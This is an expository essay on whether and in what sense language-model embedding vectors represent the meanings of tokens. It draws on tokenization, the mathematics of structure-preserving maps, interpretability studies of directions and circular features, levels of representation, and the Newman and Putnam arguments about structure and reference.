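# What a representation requires: when vectors count as representing the meanings of tokens

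## Tokens, their meanings and their vectors

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and does arithmetic on these vectors to make its prediction. People who build and study such models usually describe the vectors in terms of meaning. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines embeddings as "vectors that represent the meanings of tokens and concepts inside the network". Mathematicians and philosophers of mind also use the word "represent", and they attach conditions to it. Judging whether a model's vectors meet such conditions requires knowing what the vectors are and what they are supposed to represent.

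### How text becomes vectors

The first step cuts the text into tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, and developers build the vocabulary with an algorithm before they train the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft, work through one common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, on the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". The algorithm starts from single characters and counts adjacent pairs. The pair "n" and "e" appears four times, and no pair is more frequent, so the algorithm joins them into a new unit, "ne". It counts again, joins "ne" and "w" into "new", and a few merges later has built the prefix "re". Real vocabularies come from tens of thousands of merges over a very large body of text and hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

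The algorithm forms tokens based only on how often characters occur together, so tokens may not match units of meaning. Most common English words become single tokens, but the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how", and keeps lower-case "anyhow" whole after a space. It splits words in other languages more. The 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens, and the Spanish word "hondo" (deep) becomes "h" and "ondo", where "h" has no clear meaning. The phrase "the meaning of a token" therefore suits tokens that are whole words, but for other tokens, only a run of several has a meaning anyone could state.

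Philosophers use "token" differently, for a particular instance of a word, such as marks in a particular place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* entry gives the example of someone erasing the last two words on a blackboard. A language model's token is closer to what philosophers call a type, because it is one vocabulary entry however often it appears. Each appearance in a text is an occurrence. The word "the" has three occurrences in "A dog chased the cat past the shed and up the stairs".

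Every token has an index, and the model holds an embedding table with one row of numbers per index. For the input "thanks for all the", Jurafsky and Martin give the illustrative indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model copies out those four rows. Each row has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. Even a small model has a large table. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, it has about 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers, or some 254 million numbers, which is roughly 30 percent of the model, according to the online tutorial *Embeddings*.

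These numbers start out random and are adjusted during training. The model predicts the next token over billions of tokens of text, and after each prediction the training procedure changes the numbers to make the right token more probable. After "I hired a pet sitter to feed my", the next word may well be "dog" or "cat" and is very unlikely to be "chair". Over many such cases, the row for "dog" ends up closer to the row for "cat" than to the row for "chair".

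A row from the table is only a starting point. The transformer, the standard design for language models, passes it through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer adds something to the vector. The component that brings in material from other positions in the text is attention. In simplified form, attention computes for position i a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including that position:

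aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weights α add up to one and are larger where xⱼ is more similar to xᵢ. (Working models first multiply each x by further learned matrices, so that a vector can be used differently in the comparison and in the sum.) In the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the table row for "bank" is the same as in a sentence about loans, but attention can mix in information from "pond". In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached a word such as "tired" or "wide" that would show what "it" refers to, so the vector for "it" may draw on both the chicken and the road.

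Jurafsky and Martin note that a token's vector in the highest layers usually represents the following token, because the model is trained to predict what comes next. "The vector for Monday" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean the fixed row in the table or the state at some layer for one occurrence of the word, and a claim about representation can be true of one and false of the other.

### What a token might mean

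The word "Monday" is a string of letters with an index in a vocabulary, and its vector is a list of numbers. The word's meaning is different from both, and there are several accounts of what that meaning is.

One account takes a word's meaning to be its referent, the thing in the world it picks out. The textbook *Philosophy of Language* presents this referential theory as natural and appealing but raises serious objections to it. The words "water" and "H2O", which Jurafsky and Martin discuss, show one difficulty. Both pick out the same stuff, and swapping one for the other keeps a sentence true, yet "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. Jurafsky and Martin count that difference as part of the meaning.

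A meaning can also be a set of properties. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words on three scales, which measured pleasantness, emotional intensity and degree of control. On these scales "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. These three numbers form a vector in which each position is easy to interpret.

Conceptual role semantics identifies the meaning of an expression with its role in inference (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Conceptual Role Semantics*). On this view, understanding "Monday" includes being ready to infer "tomorrow is Tuesday" from "today is Monday". Its defenders single out inference rather than use in general because some expressions, such as "um" and "abracadabra", have a use but no meaning.

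Linguists who work with word statistics are content with the broader notion. Under their distributional hypothesis, words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. In counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "strawberry" 60 times, but near "digital" only 5 times, while "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and near "cherry" twice. Each word's row of counts is also a vector.

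Showing that a vector represents a meaning is much harder on some of these accounts than on others. If the meaning of "Monday" is its pattern of use, a vector that training has fitted to that pattern already has some claim to represent it. If the meaning is the day itself, the same training is much weaker evidence. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to coordinates on a map, except that latitude and longitude refer to places on Earth, while an embedding's coordinates refer only to each other. Whether that is right is a question about grounding, which is whatever makes a vector about one thing in the world and not another. Many words also have more than one meaning. "Mouse" names a rodent and a device for moving a cursor, and a table with one row for "mouse" has to use the same vector for both.

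### Vehicle and content

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* separates the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, and any effects the representation has come through it. The content is how the vehicle represents things as being, and it comes with a condition under which the representation is accurate. In a mercury thermometer, the vehicle is the column of mercury, and the content might be that the room is at 20 degrees. PhilPapers' *Varieties of Representation* gives the example of a digital thermometer, which can have the same content with a quite different vehicle.

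Some would reject the thermometer as an example. The encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* reports a proposal that a thing represents an object only if it can stand for that object when that object is absent, and mercury in a thermometer fails this test. A street map of Lisbon passes, because it still stands for Lisbon when it is in Oslo. The map's vehicle is ink on paper, and its content is a layout of streets. The map can be wrong about where a street runs, but the ink by itself is neither right nor wrong.

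In a language model the vehicle is the vector, or strictly the state of the computer's memory that holds it. "The vectors for cat and dog lie close together" is a statement about vehicles, and anyone with the model's numbers can check it by calculating the distance. To get from there to a statement about animals, such as "Cats and dogs are alike", someone has to interpret distance between vectors as difference between animals.

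### Three kinds of correspondence

An interpretation of this sort is a mapping, and mathematicians grade mappings by how much structure they preserve.

A one-to-one correspondence between two sets A and B pairs each member of A with exactly one member of B, and each member of B with exactly one member of A. In symbols, it is a function f from A to B such that for each b in B there is exactly one a in A with f(a) = b. For example, seven days and seven coat hooks are in one-to-one correspondence if each day has its own hook. Any of the 5,040 ways to assign the hooks works, regardless of the order of the days.

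A homomorphism does respect structure. Suppose A has an operation ∗ that combines two members into a third, and B has an operation ∘. Then f is a homomorphism if, for all a and b in A,

f(a ∗ b) = f(a) ∘ f(b).

Combining and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then combining. For example, let f send a whole number of days to its remainder after division by seven, so 9 goes to 2 and 10 goes to 3. Adding first gives 19, whose remainder is 5, and adding the remainders also gives 2 + 3 = 5. (If the remainders add up to seven or more, we subtract seven.) This mapping loses information, since 2, 9 and 16 all go to 2, but it preserves addition.

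An isomorphism is a homomorphism that is also one-to-one, so it keeps distinct elements distinct. The function f(a) = 2ᵃ is an isomorphism from the integers with addition to the powers of two with multiplication. It sends 3 to 8 and 4 to 16, and it sends their sum, 7, to 8 × 16 = 128. If the structure consists of relations rather than operations, an isomorphism has to preserve them in both directions, so a stands in the relation to b if and only if f(a) stands in the matching relation to f(b).

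A mapping can preserve addition but not multiplication, so the claim that the vectors have the same structure as the meanings is incomplete unless it specifies the relations and operations involved.

### Seven days on a circle

These ideas are easier to work with in a small artificial example than in vectors of several thousand numbers. The example has seven tokens, "Monday" to "Sunday", numbered from d = 0 to d = 6. Each token has the vector (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), so the days are equally spaced around a circle of radius one.

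| Day | d | Vector (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

The represented domain is the set of things the vectors are supposed to represent, together with their structure. Here it is the days of the week with the operation "one day later", which takes Monday to Tuesday and Sunday back to Monday. A circle suits this domain better than a line. With the days at 0 to 6 on a line, the step from Sunday to Monday would be a long jump backwards, whereas on the circle every day is about 0.87 from the next. Rotating by one seventh of the circle, about 51 degrees, takes each day's vector to the next day's. The commutation condition is the general requirement that operations on vectors match operations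 on meanings in this way.

The example covers only a small part of what "Monday" means. The vector (1, 0) does not record that Monday is a working day in many countries, or that it is a day at all.

### Three questions about an interpretation

In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) separate three questions: which interpretation someone assigns to the vectors, whether the vectors really stand for the things assigned to them, and what makes them stand for those things. Concluding from the table that (0.62, 0.78) represents Tuesday runs these questions together.

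The table is a complete answer to the first question for the seven days, and would be even if no program ever used the numbers. The second question is whether this pair of numbers stands for Tuesday in a working system. The third is what about the system, its history or its surroundings makes the pair stand for Tuesday rather than, for instance, the second note of a seven-note scale.

Giunti and Garavaglia take up the first question. In their framework, a whole vector refers to an object, each position in the vector is interpreted as a property, and the number at that position is the object's value for that property. In the circle example, the vector (0.62, 0.78) refers to Tuesday. The first position could stand for closeness to Monday, which is highest for Monday itself and lowest for Thursday and Friday. The second is positive for the three days after Monday and negative for the three days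 before it. They say explicitly that such assignments do not explain why a given property is the right one or what grounds the reference to the object.

Interpreting each position separately is also more fragile than interpreting the vector as a whole. Rotating the entire circle by 20 degrees preserves the order of the days and the distances between them, but neither position can then be described as briefly. Individual positions are probably even harder to describe in trained models. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that the contents of a learned embedding seem "to be a grab bag of stuff".

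Ordinary usage does not keep the questions separate. Jurafsky and Martin define embeddings as vectors that represent meanings, but in describing training they say, more cautiously, that the vectors approach "a useful proxy" for a word's meaning in context. Being a useful proxy for a meaning is weaker than representing it. The temperature in one room is a useful proxy for the temperature next door, but a thermometer in the first room does not represent the temperature in the second.

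## Stating which vectors are said to represent which meanings

The sentence "this vector represents Tuesday" can't be tested until we specify which part of the vector does the representing, whether "Tuesday" means a date, a word or a place in a cycle, how to get from the numbers to the day, and what "represents" implies. Anyone who decides these points after looking at the numbers can nearly always make the sentence true. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers who study the internals of language models to specify beforehand what quantity they are looking for, which changes to the model would reveal it, and which rival hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish. For a claim about vectors and meanings, this means specifying five things: the vehicle, the represented domain, the map between them, the class of maps allowed, and the strength of the claim.

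### Single coordinates

The smallest vehicle is a single coordinate, one of the thousands of numbers in a token vector. A claim such as "the 812th number represents being a day of the week" would be easy to check, but models that do the same job can have different coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image-recognition networks with comparable accuracy. One encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers starting with 0.82 and −0.34, and the other as 2,048 numbers starting with −0.47 and 0.65. The numbers depend on each network's design and random starting values, but the angles between the vectors for related items tend to be similar across networks.

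For language models there is a short proof that predictions do not fix the coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look at a model's last step. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it holds an output vector γ(y) for every token y that might come next. The score of y is the dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

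P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix A⁻¹ undoes. Replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y), and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))ᵀ(Aγ(y)) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y),

which is the old score. For example, let λ = (2, 1) and γ = (3, 1), with score 6 + 1 = 7. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, γ becomes (4, 1). The matching A⁻ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so λ becomes (2, −1), and the score is 8 − 1 = 7 again. Adding one fixed vector to every γ(y) makes no difference either, because it shifts all the scores for a given text equally and softmax ignores such a shift.

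The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for the old vectors and the new ones. The same A also changes angles, taking the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If content has to make a difference to what a model predicts, only properties that such changes preserve can carry content. The scores stay the same, parallel differences between vectors stay parallel, and vectors in a common plane stay in a common plane. Points on a circle keep their order around the loop, although the circle may become an ellipse.

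### When coordinates do matter

Some steps inside a transformer treat coordinates one at a time. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the vector's average from every coordinate, rescales the result and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) contrasts this with attention, whose scores stay the same if we rotate all the vectors and rotate the attention matrices to match. With layer normalisation, rotating the vector first generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer are therefore not interchangeable.

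The training method can also favour particular coordinates. Most developers train with Adam, an algorithm that gives each number in the model its own step size, based on the squares of past gradients. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) made copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained indistinguishable when trained with plain gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent. Two earlier papers support this. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after their parameters are rotated. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces the abnormally large values in a few coordinates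 of transformer states to optimisers like Adam, and nearly eliminates those values by doing the optimiser's averaging in rotated coordinates.

A coordinate can be special without having a meaning. If its value is very large because of Adam's step sizes, that size is no evidence that the coordinate stands for anything. Anyone who names a single coordinate as the vehicle, as Giunti and Garavaglia do when they give every position a property, needs further evidence from the model.

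### Directions

Most researchers attribute meanings to directions in the space of vectors. Under the linear representation hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French, as such directions. Park and colleagues found three versions of the hypothesis in use. In the subspace version, the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between those for "queen" and "king". In the measurement version, a linear formula gives the concept's probability from the vector. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing others.

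They connect the three by defining a concept through pairs of words that differ in nothing else. The concept male⇒female has a direction γ̄ if, for each pair, the second word's output vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of γ̄. Measurement follows almost at once. Suppose the next token is either "king" or "queen". The logarithm of the odds for "queen" is the difference between the two scores:

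λ(x)ᵀγ(queen) − λ(x)ᵀγ(king) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = αλ(x)ᵀγ̄,

with α a positive number that depends on the pair. A direction found this way differs from a probe, a small model that someone trains to read a property from the vectors. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for sex could pick up on French, and the direction from word pairs would not.

Intervention uses a matching direction among the context vectors λ(x). Adding it to a context vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves causally separable concepts unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Sex and language can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

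Researchers also want to say how similar two concepts are, and for that they need angles, which A can change. Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Assuming that one such concept reveals nothing about another in a randomly chosen vocabulary word, they arrive at

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′,

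where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together over the vocabulary. Multiplying all the output vectors by A turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the extra factors cancel, so this quantity survives the change. It is still partly a convention. The conditions leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to one for simplicity.

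They tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did, even though they calculated the direction without the pair being tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The French⇒Spanish direction separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the male⇒female direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most probable next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male⇒female vector changed it to "queen", and a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The researchers were surprised that the ordinary dot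 product also did fairly well, though it made word frequency look related to many unrelated concepts.

This is good evidence for directions at the last step of one model. It does not extend to the intermediate layers, which the theory does not cover. Even at the last step, the fit is approximate, partly because words like "queen" have several meanings.

Many concepts, such as "animal", also have no natural opposite to pair them with. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give such a concept a vector with a length as well as a direction. With a suitable choice of origin, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same positive dot product with the animal vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is then represented by a solid with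 one corner for each member. In a hierarchy, the vector for a broader concept is perpendicular to the differences between the vectors for the narrower concepts within it. For example, the animal vector has to be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, because pushing a text towards animals in general should not make mammals more likely relative to birds. Estimates for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by such hierarchies, fitted this pattern in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

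### Circles and other curves

A single direction suits a concept that runs between two ends, but the days of the week and the months repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that both appear in order around a circle in the internal states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper calls a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be split if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, since the second must be zero when the first is at its maximum. The circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, but no single direction captures it.

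Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such circles come from. For any two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the rate at which they appear near each other and PᵢPⱼ the rate we would expect by chance. Simple embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate a table with entries close to

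Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

For the twelve months, this entry depends almost entirely on how many months apart i and j are, so each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Any such table breaks down into sine and cosine waves, which are the coordinates of the learned vectors. A wave that completes n cycles a year has a strength proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ describes how slowly the association between months fades with distance. The slowest wave is therefore the strongest, and its cosine and sine parts trace a circle. The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane into a saddle. A table for seven days with the same symmetry would yield cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), the coordinates in the seven-day example.

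The months closely matched the predicted shape both in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of the model Gemma 2 2B. When Karkada and colleagues reset all associations between one month and another in the data to chance level, vectors of 1,000 numbers still placed the months around a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Ten such seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. "May" was out of place in the fixed word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded over the layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

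The theory covers simple embedding models and does not yet explain why it succeeds with larger ones. It also only partly determines how round the circle of months is. If a model has separate tables for words and for their contexts, the objective again fixes the word vectors only up to an invertible matrix. Karkada and colleagues get a definite shape by assuming a particular starting point for training, but the order of the months around the loop does not depend on that assumption.

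### The represented domain

Even if a circle of vectors is what does the representing, it is unclear whether it represents seven separate days or continuous time through the week. Engels and colleagues favoured continuous time, because phrases for early hours moved the vector towards the previous day and phrases for late hours moved it towards the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but reached a different conclusion. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size, and 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes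 on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the state towards the centre, close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than into the gap between the days. Tests that altered the vectors during a run also favoured seven separate states. The seven days are therefore the better-supported domain for this model. The result may not carry over to colour or other things that vary continuously, because days come in a fixed number.

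The description of the items in the domain can also be too specific or too general for the evidence. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, cite the nerve cells that frogs use to catch prey. Researchers have known about these cells for decades but still disagree over whether they represent food or small moving objects.

### The map and the maps allowed

The encoding map assigns a vector to each member of the domain, and the decoding map assigns vectors back to members. For the days, one encoding map sends each day to the average of its states over many sentences, and a decoding map could pick the day with the nearest average. These details affect the result. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that the states for a single weekday were scattered over a radius of 0.65, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, both measured in units of the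 circle's radius. Most of the scatter came from the earlier words, which shifted all seven days together. When they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the days formed seven distinct clusters.

If any map from vectors to meanings is allowed, the claim that the vectors represent those meanings has almost no content. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the eye already contain the identity of the object in view, and a complicated enough decoder could extract it, just as someone with the key can read an encrypted file. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, because the next layer or brain area could apply one in a single step. This is only a rule of thumb, since single neurons can compute some nonlinear functions, and sparse connections may make some linear ones impossible to compute in one step.

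The class of allowed maps also determines which facts about the vectors matter to the claim. If every invertible linear map is allowed, a circle and an ellipse support the same claim. If only rotations and uniform rescalings are allowed, the claim includes equal spacing, which can turn out to be false. Allowing any linear map can also make the claim too easy to satisfy. Llama's states have 4,096 coordinates, and with only seven averages to place, some linear map will almost always put the days on a circle in any order. The choice of plane should therefore depend only on the vectors, not on the calendar order of the days.

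### The strength of the claim

Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of representation: a state carries information, the information is useful for some goal, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. They group these aspects into three levels. They consider the levels suited to different kinds of research and none better than another.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a thermometer in one room represents the temperature of the next room if the two warm up together. This definition is enough for studying how much information a network retains about its input, but it doesn't account for error. People wearing prism glasses reach to the wrong side of an object, yet their visual states carry as much information about its position as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't determine which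 one thing a state represents, since a state correlates with many things at once. And it is awkward for representations of imagined things, because there is no state of the world for them to correlate with.

Level 2 requires information that is relevant to a goal, a format the system could use, or both. Researchers typically test whether a linear decoder can extract the information. Claims at this level have the form "[relevant information] is represented in [layer or area] in [format]" and explain how a system could perform a task. They also help explain what successive layers do, since processing cannot add information about the input but can make it easier to use. Level 2 also allows for error. If the job of a brain area is to detect faces, its response to an electrical outlet is a mistake, whereas at Level 1 the area represents faces or outlets. But whether a state counts as a representation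 at Level 2 depends on the researcher's assumptions about the goal and the decoder, and the state may have no effect on anything.

At Level 3, the state has to make a difference to later processing or behaviour. Such claims explain how the system works and can trace a particular error to a particular state. The evidence usually comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the state. For example, stimulating one area of a monkey's brain changes the monkey's judgements about which way dots are moving. Level 3 often leaves format and exact content unsettled, as with the frog. It also excludes states that are not yet in use, such as the memory of a foreign phrase learned by sound and understood only later.

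Naming the level removes some apparent disagreements. Suppose a layer's states predict when a model will refuse a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Baker and colleagues would say that the model does represent refusal there at Level 1, and also at Level 2 if the decoder is simple enough. Both groups can agree on what the experiment found while differing over when to use the word "represents".

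### The seven-day claim in full

For the days of the week, a testable claim could read as follows.

- **Vehicle:** In Llama-3.1-8B, take the layer-2 state at the weekday's token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Subtract the average of the seven states that result from putting each day into the same sentence. The vehicle is the part of the remainder that lies in the plane where the seven days' averages differ most.
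- **Represented domain:** The seven days, with the operation "one day later". Hours and degrees of certainty are not included.
- **Map:** The encoding map sends each day to its average over a fixed set of sentences. The decoding map sends a state to the day whose average is closest in angle.
- **Maps allowed:** Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling of the plane, chosen once for all sentences.
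- **Strength:** Level 2. The plane holds the day in a form that later layers could read, whether or not any of them does.

The claim is false if decoding gives the wrong day for more than 5 percent of new sentences, if the averages are out of calendar order around the centre, or if the angle between any two neighbouring days differs from 51 degrees by more than 10.

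## Why a correspondence alone is not enough

The claim about Llama's weekday vectors is specific enough that it could turn out to be false. Many claims are looser and rest only on finding a correspondence between some vectors and a set of things. Some correspondence exists between any two sets of the same size, so finding one is no evidence that the vectors represent those things unless something limits which correspondences count.

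### 5,040 ways to match a week

Suppose seven points are equally spaced around a circle and numbered 0 to 6. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to assign one day of the week to each point. One assignment follows the calendar, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on. A scrambled one puts Monday at 0, Tuesday at 3, Wednesday at 1, Thursday at 6, Friday at 2, Saturday at 5 and Sunday at 4.

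The scrambled assignment puts Tuesday almost opposite Monday, but we can still make it preserve the order of the week by defining a new relation among the points. We define "follows" by listing the pairs for which it holds: 3 follows 0, 1 follows 3, 6 follows 1, 2 follows 6, 5 follows 2, 4 follows 5, and 0 follows 4. One day comes right after another if and only if its point follows the other's point, so the assignment is an isomorphism. We can define such a relation for each of the 5,040 assignments. This takes 720 different relations, because seven assignments that differ only in where the week starts can share one.

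But suppose we settle on the relation first, so that "follows" means "is one seventh of the circle further on". Then only 7 of the 5,040 assignments mirror the week, or 14 if the week may run in either direction.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Newman (1928) raised this problem against the philosopher Bertrand Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Russell had argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the world that causes them. For example, the physical causes of high and low notes must be ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, but we can't know what that property is in itself.

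The mathematician Newman first made "structure" precise. Two systems have the same structure if there is an isomorphism between them. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots when those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

On Russell's view, all we can say about the outside world is that some relation R gives it a certain structure W. But any collection with the right number of members has structure W under some relation. We can pair its members with the dots of a diagram that has structure W, and let R hold between two members whenever a line joins their dots. Russell's statement is therefore true of every collection of that size, and we learn only the size from it. Demopoulos and Friedman object in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that everything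 we could know about the world, apart from the number of things in it, would then follow from logic, even though whether matter consists of atoms is a question for evidence.

Newman showed that it doesn't help to exclude relations that are only lists of pairs, which he called "fictitious". He took four objects and the relation that holds only between the first and each of the others. Defined as a list of pairs, this relation is fictitious. But if the objects are named a, α, β and γ, the real relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between the same pairs. Demopoulos and Friedman show that the method is general, because any real relation between items in a diagram carries over to the objects we pair with them. Anyone who still wants to exclude some relations then has to separate important ones from trivial ones, but Newman replied that nobody can compare the importance of relations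 when they know only which objects the relations hold between.

Some philosophers think the objection fails against Russell's theory. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a specific structure and is far from trivial, because we know how the relations among the objects are arranged, though not which objects they are.

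Whoever is right about Russell, researchers who study vectors are in a better position than he was, because they can calculate distances and angles instead of speaking of "some relation or other". Newman accepted that a statement about the structure produced by a specified relation can be informative. His objection therefore applies to researchers who find a correspondence and then choose a relation to fit it.

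### Putnam's permutations

A definite relation among the vectors does not determine what the vectors are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the equivalent problem for words. He argued that knowing which sentences of a language are true does not settle what its words refer to. The days of the week are enough to show how his argument works.

1. Start with the ordinary interpretation, on which "Friday" refers to Friday and "is a working day" applies to Monday through Friday.
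2. Choose a permutation π, which is a one-to-one map from the set of objects to itself. Here π moves each day to the next.
3. Give every name a new referent by applying π to the old one, so that "Friday" refers to Saturday and "Saturday" to Sunday.
4. Change every predicate in the same way, so that "is a working day" applies to Tuesday through Saturday.

Under the new interpretation, "Friday" refers to Saturday and "working day" applies to Tuesday through Saturday, so "Friday is a working day" is still true. "Saturday is a working day" is still false, because "Saturday" now refers to Sunday. In general, if π maps each original referent to its new one, the new version of a relation holds between π(a) and π(b) exactly when the old version held between a and b. Longer sentences with "not", "and" or "every" also keep their truth values, so the complete list of true sentences fits both interpretations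 equally well.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the argument to possible situations. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" by letting the referents of "cat" and "mat" vary with the situation. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and no cherry is on a quark. The sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before, although "cat" refers to cherries in two of the three cases.

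According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam offered the result as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how we think about it. He did not himself believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* records that he later gave up the wider family of arguments this one belongs to.

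After decoding the seven vectors, we can apply π, which shifts each day to the next. The vector that decoded to Monday now decodes to Tuesday, and rotating by one seventh of the circle still matches "one day later". Seven interpretations, one for each possible shift, fit the circle equally well. Information about working days would exclude six of them, but only if "working day" keeps its ordinary meaning. If we permute its meaning in the same way, all seven fit again.

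Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument and explains where he thinks it fails. Suppose someone adds a constraint, for example that a word must have the right causal connection to its referent. Putnam answers that this is "just more theory" because it adds sentences about causation, which we can reinterpret as well. Lewis replies that Putnam misunderstands the constraint, because the correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make the sentences about it true. If reference requires a causal connection, that connection either exists or doesn't, whatever anyone takes the word "cause" to mean.

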